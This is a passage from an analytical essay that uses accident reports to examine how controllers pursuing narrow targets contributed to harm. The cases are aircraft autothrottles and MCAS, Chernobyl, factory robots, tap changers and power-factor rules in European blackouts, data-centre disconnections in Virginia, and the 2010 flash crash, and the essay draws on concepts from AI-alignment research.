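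The autopilot better illustrates a narrow target. It had the correct height and was working as designed, but it held the glide path by letting airspeed fall until the aircraft was close to a stall.

The crew had several chances to notice the problem. The word "RETARD" appeared on their displays, and the airspeed indicator began to flash at 126 knots. But air traffic control had brought the aircraft onto the glide path from above, so it had to lose both speed and height, and idle thrust looked normal for a while. The pilots were also still completing the landing checklist, which the airline's rules required them to finish by 1,000 feet in poor visibility. The captain was instructing the first officer, who was training on the route.

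At 460 feet the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column, warned of an approaching stall. The first officer pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took over, which probably interrupted him, and the autothrottle, still switched on, pulled the throttles back to idle. Someone pushed them fully forward nine seconds after the warning began, but the aircraft had already stalled about 350 feet above the ground, too low to recover. The Dutch Safety Board says that a correct and immediate response to the stick shaker would have kept the aircraft flying.

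If the left altimeter had read correctly, the autothrottle would have held its target speed and the flight would probably have landed normally. But the autopilot would still have prioritised the glide path over airspeed. If the engines had been at idle for another reason, it would presumably have raised the nose in the same way.

### Two plant accidents that fit less well

IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the UN's nuclear agency, does not support blaming the automatic power regulators for the reactor explosion on 26 April 1986. The accident looks like a case of a controller holding its variable while the plant became unsafe. The regulators were meant to hold power at a chosen level, and for about 20 minutes before the final test, power was stable at around 200 megawatts of heat while the reactor was in an extremely dangerous state.

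The main danger was a low reactivity margin, a measure of how much control-rod capacity remained in the core. The operating procedures required an immediate shutdown if the margin fell to the equivalent of 15 rods, and calculations after the accident put it at six to eight. The operators had withdrawn rods to compensate for xenon, a neutron-absorbing gas that had built up after an earlier cut in power. A Soviet analysis considered 13 explanations of the accident, including failure of an automatic controller, and found that the recorded data contradicted all but one, a fault in the control rods. When fully withdrawn rods went back in, their graphite sections at first increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. The emergency shutdown may therefore have set off the final surge, though the IAEA report says that nobody knows for certain what started it.

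Chernobyl is better evidence about an incomplete safeguard. The automatic protection system did not include the reactivity margin, which a computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate. A live reading might have led the operators to stop, but they thought of the margin mainly as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, and a reading would not have corrected the design of the control rods.

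The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is another doubtful case. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The control system showed this valve as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE also blames poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, control screens without an overview of the process, too many alarms, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

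A correct valve indication would have shown the operators why the vessel was filling, but they would still have faced as many alarms and had to decide whether to shut down. The pressure to keep the unit running looks like pursuit of a narrow target, but by people rather than a controller. The false indication and poor maintenance explain more of the accident than any control loop does.

### Robots with no model of people

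In accidents involving industrial robots, the machine had often measured everything it was built to measure. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Larry Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years, identified from the records of a national census of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths, and in 78% a robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Many of these workers were maintaining the robot.

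A conventional factory robot has no model of people. Its program gives it a sequence of positions, and a controller in each joint drives the arm from one to the next. If a worker blocks the arm, it falls behind its programmed position, and the joint controllers may respond to the error by pushing harder, just as they would against friction or a heavy load.

Even so, following a programmed path is a borderline case of optimisation. The joint controllers reduce an error, so they count as simple optimisers in the loose sense, but the robot as a whole repeats a sequence that somebody else chose and does not adjust it to get a better result. A worker struck by a fast-moving arm may die before any controller has an error to correct. The harm then comes from blind repetition and has little to do with persistence towards a target.

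The robot could reach every position exactly and still hit someone, so more accurate joint sensors would not have helped. A sensor that detects people and triggers a protective stop could prevent many such deaths, but it would help less when a maintenance worker has to switch off or bypass the protection to reach the machine. The census records don't show in how many of the 41 deaths the robot was moving as programmed, and some probably involved a bug or an unexpected restart.

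### Are these really sensor, design or management failures?

An engineer could object that the narrow target explains very little about these accidents. Repairing the sensor would have prevented the crashes of flights 610, 302 and 1951. All three are therefore cases of false measurement, by the rough test of whether the harm remains after such a repair.

Bad sensor readings started the accidents, but they don't explain why the accidents were fatal. The Lion Air aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty vane the night before it crashed. The stick shaker operated for most of that flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, who had a third pilot with them in the cockpit, switched off the stabiliser's electric motors and landed safely. This is about as close as an accident investigation gets to rerunning an event without the controller. The crews were different,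 but the earlier flight shows that pilots could cope with the faulty vane once MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser.

After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both vanes agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The first change concerns the measurement, and the other two limit what MCAS can do if the measurement is still wrong. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), likewise lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority as separate safety issues.

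It is fair to call all three crashes design failures as well as failures of the rule, since Boeing's engineers wrote the rule. They left things out of it partly because they expected pilots to handle them. The Indonesian investigators' list of contributing factors, reproduced in World of Aviation (2019), includes wrong assumptions about how crews would respond to MCAS. Boeing had relied on pilots in a similar way before the Schiphol crash. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two flights on which false altimeter readings had put the autothrottle into "retard flare" mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in.

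Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy for an incomplete target, a person who checks regularly and intervenes, also assumes that the person will notice problems in time. The Dutch Safety Board found that nobody on flight 1951 was watching speed and attitude closely for about 24 seconds before the stall warning. The pilots on the MAX flights noticed the nose dropping at once, but they had to work out the cause while warnings were going off and the aircraft was pulling downwards.

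Crew performance also mattered in the crash of flight 302. BEA (2023), the French accident investigator, agrees with the Ethiopian report about MCAS's contribution but argues that the report should have examined more closely what the crew did between the vane's failure and the first MCAS command. If the crew had reduced thrust earlier, the aircraft would have been slower and easier to trim by hand.

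It seems that the false measurements started these accidents and the narrow rules made them much worse. The accidents are weaker evidence that a narrow target does damage when everything else is working. The autopilot on flight 1951 and the factory robots come closer to showing that, though the autopilot became dangerous only because another system had removed the thrust.

### What accident reports leave out

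Investigators report on crashes but rarely on uneventful flights, including the thousands each day on which autothrottles hold airspeed successfully. A collection of accident reports can therefore show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often it happens or whether people would do better without the controller. The 41 deaths Layne counted have the same limitation. To estimate the risk from robots, researchers would need to know how many people worked near them and for how long. They would then need to compare that risk with the deaths that robots prevented by taking over dangerous jobs.

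Near misses often go unreported. The aircraft that crashed at Schiphol had experienced two similar altimeter problems shortly before, and neither crew reported them because the fault did not recur and nobody could reproduce it on the ground. Turkish Airlines' safety department received 550 reports from cockpit crews in 2008, none of which mentioned the altimeter or an early change to "retard flare" mode. At other airlines, flight data showed several times as many false altimeter readings as pilots had reported. Boeing was receiving about 13,000 technical reports a year on this family of 737s, and very few concerned altimeter faults that affected the automatic flight system. The missing reports made the problem look rarer than it was and left out many flights on which pilots had dealt with it.

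Accident reports are better at listing causes than at weighing them. The Dutch Safety Board attributes the Schiphol crash to a combination of circumstances, each of which occurs somewhere in the world every day. It does not estimate how much the autothrottle's rule contributed compared with the late checklist or the approach from above. The Board's stated purpose is to prevent further accidents, which is a good reason to make recommendations about every factor it finds. But readers have to judge for themselves how much of the harm came from a narrow target.

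Official investigators also disagree about why the vane on flight 302 failed. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) links the failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, says that an object, most likely a bird, broke the vane off, and that the Ethiopian investigators left the evidence it gave them for this out of their final report. Both investigators' countries had a company involved, since the airline was Ethiopian and the manufacturer American. Both agree that the false reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, so the dispute is mainly about what damaged the sensor.

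Investigators sometimes revise their view of an accident's causes years later. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers accepted a Soviet account that blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the plant's operators. In their 1992 report, they moved much of the blame to the reactor's design and withdrew several claims that the operators had broken rules, though they still criticised the operators' decisions. The records were also incomplete, because the plant's data-recording program logged the positions of only nine of the reactor's 211 control rods and was interrupted by computer restarts three times in the hour before the explosion.

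## Blackout investigations: many controllers each guarding a local target

On a power grid, thousands of controllers share one network, and each controller's actions change the readings of others. Together they can do damage that none of them would do alone, even when their readings are correct. Investigators have described this in detail for two European blackouts and for a near miss in the US state of Virginia, where dozens of data centres disconnected from the grid almost at once. Overgrown trees, wrong settings and slow regulators also contributed to the European blackouts.

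### Voltage and reactive power

pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) compares voltage in a grid to pressure in a gas pipe. Electrical equipment works properly only within a certain voltage range. Too much voltage can damage insulation, and too little can make motors overheat or stall.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some power flows back and forth many times a second between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines, motors and transformers. This reactive power does no useful work, but the grid cannot run without it. Engineers measure it in megavars (MVAr) and active power, which does the work, in megawatts (MW). Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, while equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded, so voltage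 tends to fall under heavy load and rise under light load.

Grid operators can correct the voltage with generators, which can supply or absorb reactive power, or with simpler devices. A capacitor bank supplies reactive power, and a shunt reactor, which is a large coil, absorbs it. If the correction comes too late, protective trips begin to disconnect equipment, and each trip changes power flows and voltages nearby.

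### How a tap changer can worsen a shortage

A transformer has two coils of wire, and the ratio of their turns determines how much it raises or lowers the voltage. A tap changer is a switch that alters this ratio while the transformer is running. Its controller measures the voltage on the customers' side. If the voltage is too low, the controller moves the switch one step, waits, and measures again.

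This usually works well. But at a higher voltage most appliances draw more power, so the transformer takes more current from the line that supplies it. The extra current increases the voltage loss along that line, which lowers the voltage on the supply side.

In a simple example circuit, a 100-volt source feeds a 4-ohm load through two parallel lines with a combined resistance of 1 ohm. The total resistance is 5 ohms, so the current is 20 amps and the load receives its target of 80 volts. When one line fails, the line resistance doubles to 2 ohms, the current falls to 16.7 amps, and the load receives only 66.7 volts.

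The tap changer now starts raising the voltage. When a transformer multiplies the voltage by *n*, a 4-ohm load draws as much current from the line as a load of 4/*n*² ohms would without the transformer. The table shows the effect as *n* rises.

| Load as it appears from the line | Line current | Voltage on the supply side | Voltage at the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ohms | 16.7 A | 66.7 V | 66.7 V |
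| 2 ohms | 25.0 A | 50.0 V | 70.7 V |
| 1 ohm | 33.3 A | 33.3 V | 66.7 V |
| 0.5 ohms | 40.0 A | 20.0 V | 56.6 V |

The load's voltage peaks at 70.7 volts, below the 80-volt set-point, because the remaining line can deliver at most 1,250 watts and the load would need 1,600 watts to reach 80 volts. The controller still steps up whenever the voltage is too low. Beyond the peak, each step lowers the voltage, which increases the error and leads to another step. This is an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because the usual relationship between tap position and voltage reverses outside the normal range.

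Every step lowers the supply-side voltage, even the first step, which helps the load. This drop would harm other customers on the same line. If they had their own tap changers, those would also step up and draw still more current. A better rule could stop at the peak, but the other customers would still be worse off.

The circuit exaggerates what one tap changer can do, because real ones typically adjust the voltage by only about 10% either way. With *n* limited to 1.1, the load would get 68.5 volts and the supply side would drop to 62.3, so one group of customers would get slightly more voltage and others would get less. A real collapse usually requires many transformers stepping up together on a grid that is already short of reactive power.

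### South-East Europe, 21 June 2024

*Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, describes such a shortage in the western Balkans during a heatwave. Temperatures passed 40 °C in many places, and electricity use was about 10% above the average for the working week. Air conditioning made up 30–35% of consumption. The region was importing a lot of power over heavily loaded lines, which absorbed reactive power and lowered the voltage.

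At 12:09 a 400-kilovolt line in Montenegro short-circuited because vegetation had grown too close to it. Twelve minutes later the same thing happened to a line between Albania and Greece. Protection systems then disconnected three more overloaded lines, and the voltage collapsed. Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina and part of Croatia lost power, and operators finished restoring supply at about 16:00.

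The air conditioners made the voltage harder to hold. A simple electric heater draws less power when the voltage falls, which reduces the strain on the grid somewhat. But an air conditioner's motor tends to draw more current, and its thermostat keeps it running as long as the room is too warm.

Tap changers also responded to the falling voltage, mainly in Montenegro, Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. ENTSO-E lists their automatic action among the root causes of the blackout. They are a good example of controllers with a narrow target, because they were restoring the voltage on the customer side, as designed, and more accurate measurements would not have changed their response.

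It is harder to say how much the automatic tap changers contributed. Albania's tap changers had no automatic regulation, yet Albania blacked out too. Tap changers in neighbouring countries may have lowered its voltage through shared lines, but a country's grid could evidently collapse without automatic tapping of its own. CGES, Montenegro's grid operator, attributes the outage to seven causes that happened to coincide.

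Some of those causes were human. Grid operators are supposed to run the system so that it can survive the loss of any single line or power station. Their forecasts showed that it could, but after the first line failed it no longer could, and they did not detect the danger in the twelve minutes they had. Better tree-cutting or a faster response to the first failure might have prevented the blackout, even with every tap changer still in place.

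ENTSO-E recommends blocking tap changers where appropriate, given the type of load and the amount of renewable generation nearby. Customers must then tolerate low voltage for a while so that the wider grid can survive. ENTSO-E also suggests studying automatic disconnection of some customers when voltage gets too low.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the findings of the 49-member panel that investigated it.

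Most of Spain's wind and solar plants were operating at a fixed power factor, which means that their controllers kept reactive power in a constant ratio to active power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the relationship as

*Q* = *P* × tan(arccos *f*)

where *P* is active power, *Q* is the reactive power that the plant absorbs and *f* is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt it produces. If its output falls from 500 MW to 250 MW, its absorption falls from about 100 MVAr to 50. The formula does not include the local voltage. On a day when voltage is already high, a fall in output therefore raises it further, whereas a plant controlling voltage would absorb more.

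In the half hour before the blackout, power flows across the grid twice began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. This damped the oscillations, but it also left the lines more lightly loaded and the voltage rose, a side effect much like a controller's. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. By 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and the rest needed manual switching.

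Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, which Albustami and Taha estimate removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. Smaller wind and solar units also cut output or disconnected, some for unknown reasons. Market schedules can cause rapid changes like the large plants' reduction, and batteries that all respond to the same balancing price could cause similar swings.

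Three large groups of trips followed:

| Time | Generation lost | Location |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |

The plants lost at Granada had been absorbing 165 MVAr. Without them, the voltage rose at the remaining generators, and more of them crossed their own limits and tripped, which removed more absorption. Albustami and Taha describe this as positive feedback. Each trip pushed the voltage further from its target, whereas ordinary voltage control pushes it back. A percent-of-volume program can create a similar loop when its selling adds to the volume that sets its pace.

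An invented example shows how one plant's trip can cause the next. Three plants have trip limits of 421, 425 and 429 kV, and the loss of any one raises the grid voltage by 5 kV. The grid is at 420 kV when a small disturbance adds 1 kV. The first plant trips, which raises the voltage to 426 kV. The second then trips and raises it to 431 kV, and the third raises it to 436 kV. Each plant tripped to protect itself, but together the trips turned a 1 kV disturbance into a 16 kV rise. If the first plant could have stayed connected up to 423 kV, the voltage would have stopped at 421 kV.

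By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems began disconnecting customers to make up for the lost generation. They worked as designed, but the designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. *Power system stability in the age of renewable energy* (2025), by the German energy think tank Agora Energiewende, says that disconnecting customers raised the voltage further. A direct-current link to France, set to carry constant power, was the last connection to fail, at 12:33:24.

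### Narrow targets, wrong settings and poor rules

The fixed power factor is the clearest narrow target in the Iberian blackout. A plant could keep to its ratio and still push the voltage in the wrong direction. But Agora Energiewende, drawing on the Spanish grid operator's report, says that about 20% of the plants under this rule did not keep to it and absorbed less reactive power than they should have, so part of the problem was plants missing their target.

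The panel found that many protection settings did not match the requirements. Some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than they should have, and some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400-kV grid was at 417.9 kV, within the normal European range of 380 to 420 kV. Albustami and Taha point out that the relevant relays often measure voltage inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer, where it can differ from the voltage that grid operators monitor. Correct settings and better-designed local networks would probably have prevented some of the trips.

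Correct settings might not have prevented all of the disconnections. Spanish rules allowed the 400-kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same voltage. This left almost no margin even for plants with correct settings. According to Modern Power Systems, the grid was at 435.4 kV when the first of the Badajoz plants disconnected, though the loss of generation may already have affected that measurement.

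Conventional power stations were supposed to control voltage actively, but several large ones reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules required compliance at least 75% of the time but set no response time, and generators faced no financial penalty for falling short. A generator could therefore have met the standard and still been too slow in a crisis. Agora Energiewende adds that only ten such plants were scheduled to provide the service that day, the lowest number of the year by the Spanish government's count.

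Renewable plants could have helped control voltage, but a 2014 royal decree allowed them to offer only the fixed-ratio form of voltage support. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that Spain had for years required most of them to be capable of controlling voltage but had not used that capability. A reform had been pending since 2021. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, says that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had identified the problem and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. It calls this a possible lesson about slow governance.

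On 31 January, unusual voltage swings pushed a Spanish nuclear plant to one of its operating limits, and further swings occurred on 22 and 24 April. These warnings did not lead to a correction in time, and neither did the earlier altimeter faults on the aircraft that crashed at Schiphol.

### No single cause

ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, told reporters when the final report came out that "there is no single cause," according to Euronews (2026). The panel listed contributing factors including the fixed power factors, ineffective voltage control by conventional plants, manual reactors, narrow margins, and trips by both large plants and rooftop solar panels.

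The panel used simulations to test how much some of these factors mattered. More reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept the Iberian grid in step with the rest of Europe. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the grid failed because solar panels had displaced spinning generators. The panel also concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, so faster automatic control was part of the solution.

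The blackout partly fits Shah and colleagues' definition of a structural risk, in which changing any one participant would not have prevented the harm. One solar farm that controlled its voltage would have made little difference. But most renewable plants followed the same rules, and a regulator might have prevented the blackout by changing those rules for all of them.

Some plant owners had no fault records, and local network companies could not see the output of generators below 1 MW. pv magazine reports that missing data prevented the panel from finding the cause of some disconnections. The panel's figures also differ from earlier ones. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) put the second group of trips at 582 MW and 118 MW, and the third at about 1,170 MW, while the panel put the two groups at 727 MW and 928 MW.

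The panel had an unusually broad membership, but some members came from organisations involved in the events. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists members from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, CNMC, along with experts from unaffected countries, who led the work. The panel did not try to assign legal responsibility.

### What Spain has changed

The main remedy is to give renewable plants a better target. The CNMC approved new rules in June 2025, less than two months after the blackout. Plants that join the new service receive a real-time set-point from Red Eléctrica and adjust their reactive power to follow it. The service began on 17 March 2026, according to pv magazine's *Spain enables 50-plus renewable plants for real-time voltage control* (2026).

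Joining is voluntary, and uptake was slow at first. By mid-February 2026, 365 installations had applied and only 74 had passed the technical tests. CNMC's *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026) gives one reason for the reluctance. A solar plant can supply or absorb reactive power at night, but it has to buy electricity from the grid to do so, and the payment for the service might not cover the cost. The resolution changed the payments to encourage more plants to join.

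CNMC also added to the rules a simpler option that Red Eléctrica had introduced in March for plants that cannot receive live instructions. These plants follow a fixed set-point for voltage or reactive power, with no payment and no penalties. CNMC considers this better than a fixed power factor but acknowledges that the plants have little reason to provide the service at night, or to comply carefully at any time.

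Participation has since grown. In July 2026, Red Eléctrica (2026) counted 11 GW of renewable, cogeneration and waste plants in the service. Acosta (2026) reports in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* that the operator had approved 15 GW of the 32.5 GW that could take part by the end of October. More than half of the potential capacity was therefore still outside the scheme a year and a half after the blackout. An approved plant can follow the instructions when needed, but does not necessarily do so all the time.

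In the meantime, Red Eléctrica has scheduled more gas-fired plants to keep the grid stable. Its total spending on changes to market schedules for technical reasons rose from €2.06 billion in 2024 to €3.35 billion in 2025, though it says the extra precautions after the blackout account for only a minor part of the total. Acosta reports that CNMC has begun to see less use of gas plants for voltage problems as more renewable plants join.

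The panel also recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors, a maximum normal voltage of 420 kV in Spain, checks on protection settings, and emergency systems for rapid voltage changes. These recommendations are voluntary. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that CNMC has warned that nobody has ever fully tested the process for restoring power after a blackout.

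A solar plant given a voltage target in place of a power-factor target can use its electronics to supply or absorb reactive power, up to a limit. The tap changers that helped bring down a grid in 2024 were also controlling voltage, but a tap changer cannot produce reactive power, so it raises the voltage on one side by drawing more reactive power from the other. Central set-points also allow an operator to coordinate many solar plants, which a purely local rule does not.

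### Data centres leave the grid in Virginia

Consumers can set off a similar chain reaction. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, roughly 1,500 MW of data centre demand disappeared from the grid in northern Virginia. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traces the loss to an interaction between two automatic rules.

A lightning arrestor, which diverts lightning to the ground, had failed on a 230-kV line. Many line faults clear by themselves within moments, so automatic equipment usually switches a line back on after a fault. On this line, it was set to try three times at each end. Because the fault was permanent, this led to six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection cleared them all correctly.

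Data centres have batteries and generators to protect their computers from such dips. Some also counted disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switched to backup power until somebody reconnected them by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a NERC presentation, reports that about 60 separate data centre connections were involved, the largest of them 85 MW.

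Losing demand has the opposite effect to losing generation. Frequency rises because generators are producing more than customers use, and voltage rises because the lines carry less power. In this case the voltage reached 7% above nominal, and operators switched off capacitors to bring it down. NERC says neither the voltage nor the frequency reached a dangerous level.

This is a clearer example of narrow targets than either blackout. The readings were accurate, and NERC's account does not depend on faulty software or incorrect settings. The line equipment was set up to restore a line, and the data centres' equipment to protect their power supply. Neither rule accounted for the other, or for what would happen if many data centres disconnected together. Because the harm was small, the case is better evidence of how this kind of failure happens than of how dangerous it is.

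Two years later, on 22 July 2026, another fault on a 230-kV line in the same area caused about 3,800 MW of demand to disconnect from the grid. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states, describes two waves. In the first, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, and the grid's voltage rose. The high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. As in Spain, equipment that disconnected to protect itself pushed the voltage closer to the limits of the equipment still connected. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest event of its kind that PJM has experienced. Operators regained control within nine minutes, and the grid again suffered no serious harm.

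Grid engineers had seen the problem before with generators. In 2016, two tornadoes damaged power lines in South Australia, and the resulting voltage dips triggered protection systems that cut output at nine wind farms. The state drew more power from its neighbour, the line between them overloaded and tripped, and about 850,000 customers lost power. PJM introduced voluntary guidelines in 2019 to keep wind and solar plants connected during minor disturbances, and it is now considering similar requirements for data centres.

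A data centre's owner has good reason to set sensitive limits. Switching to backup power too often costs relatively little, whereas damaged equipment or an interrupted service can be very expensive. The grid bears most of the risk from an unnecessary disconnection, so owners are unlikely to relax their settings enough without being asked. Owners also know better than grid operators what their equipment can tolerate, which makes it difficult to set one limit for everyone.

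In its January 2025 review, NERC asked grid companies to study how much demand they could lose in a fault and to consider this when setting automatic reclosing. According to *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, a summary by the consultancy Certrec, NERC's later formal recommendations call on grid companies to set connection requirements for large loads and to coordinate with grid planners so that requirements for staying connected through voltage disturbances are met. As of August 2026, data centres were still not subject to NERC's reliability standards. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM does not expect these to include minimum requirements for staying connected during voltage and frequency disturbances, which NERC is due to address in 2027.

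## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010: the official account and its tests

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes. It regained almost all of them in the next 15 minutes, and no news explained either move. That September, staff at two US regulators, the CFTC (for futures markets) and the SEC (for stock markets), explained the crash in an account that gave a central role to one company's execution algorithm, which aimed to sell a fixed share of trading volume. The exchange, a data firm and several groups of researchers have since tested this account against trading records.

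### The official account

The algorithm sold E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000. Selling E-minis makes money when the index falls, so investors who own shares use it as insurance.

The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes a market that was already volatile and had fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. It sold through a program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

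High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use computers to trade many times a second and try to hold very little at any moment. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold either shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, to profit from any gap in price. These sales carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the stock market.

Prices fell steeply from about 2:41. The high-frequency traders had bought a few thousand contracts and now began to sell them, often to one another. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators' staff call this a "hot potato" effect. This trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster.

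By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the number that morning. A safeguard at CME, the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match them. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its earlier level.

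Individual shares fared worse. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a chosen level, and these orders reached the market when few people were buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, repeat the example of Accenture, a consulting firm whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and returned to $39.51 by 2:50. Shares could trade at a cent because some dealers kept "stub quotes" in the order book, which are placeholder offers at prices they never expected anyone to accept.

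The staff compared the order with another very large E-mini sale that the same company had made within the previous year. For that sale, the company used manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, whereas the whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

### A toy model of the feedback

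A toy model shows how a volume target can speed up its own selling. Suppose other traders exchange *B* contracts a minute for their own reasons, and total volume is *V*. The program sells 0.09*V*. Each contract it sells causes *k* further trades, as intermediaries pass it from one to another. Total volume is then *V* = *B* + 0.09*V*(1 + *k*), so it settles at

*V* = *B* / (1 − 0.09(1 + *k*))

Volume settles at 2.2 times *B* when *k* = 5 and at 5.3 times *B* when *k* = 8. Once *k* passes about 10, each contract sold leads to more than one further sale by the program, and volume grows without limit.

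The program reacts to the previous minute's volume, so the growth takes time. In the table, *B* is set at 10,000 contracts a minute, and total volume is also 10,000 when the program starts.

| Further trades per contract sold (*k*) | Volume in minute 1 | Minute 3 | Minute 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,900 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 15,400 | 19,900 | 21,700 | 21,700 |
| 8 | 18,100 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 52,600 |
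| 12 | 21,700 | 51,400 | 272,000 | never |

With the same instructions and at the settled volumes, the program would need about 76 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts if *k* were 0, 38 minutes if it were 5, and 16 minutes if it were 8.

The real sale sped up in a similar way. On the three days before the crash, about 5,900 E-minis changed hands per minute. At that rate, selling at the 9% target would have taken about two hours and 20 minutes. The speed-up doesn't prove that the loop was responsible, because volume on 6 May was high for other reasons too, and nobody has measured *k*.

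The model also does not include prices. Passing a contract from one trader to another adds to volume without adding a lasting buyer, so high volume could lead the program to sell more as if the market could absorb it. Prices fall once the other traders hold as many contracts as they are willing to.

### The seller's share of volume

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied to the staff findings the day after their release. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

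These figures are compatible with the staff account. If the program sold 35,000 contracts by the time the price reached its low, it sold the other 40,000 afterwards. Its share of volume is also a poor guide to its effect, since the rule was designed to keep that share at or below 9% however much it sold. In the toy model, the program's share is 9% in both the calm and the frantic market. A high-frequency trader that buys and resells the same contract ten times also adds a lot to volume but nothing to the number of contracts that somebody else has to hold.

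The figure of less than 5% is harder to reconcile with the simple version of the feedback story. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume makes up 5% of the current minute's volume only if volume has grown by 80%. Either volume was growing about that fast, or the program was falling behind its target. In both cases, other people's selling was growing faster than the program's.

CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a customer's use of it, but its evidence that the same program sold 40,000 contracts during the recovery deserves weight. Prices rose during those sales even though the program's rule and target hadn't changed.

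### Did the program take liquidity or supply it?

The data firm Nanex argued that the regulators had described the program wrongly. Waddell & Reed gave Nanex its trading records, and Barclays certified them as authentic, according to ai-CIO, a magazine for institutional investors. In a 2012 text that a forum user, kbit, reposted as *Nanex ~ The SEC Redefines Liquidity (when it's convenient)*, Nanex says that the program always posted offers above the best bid and waited for buyers. Nanex's account implies that the program never sold directly to someone whose bid was already in the book, and that it would have stopped selling if buyers had stopped coming.

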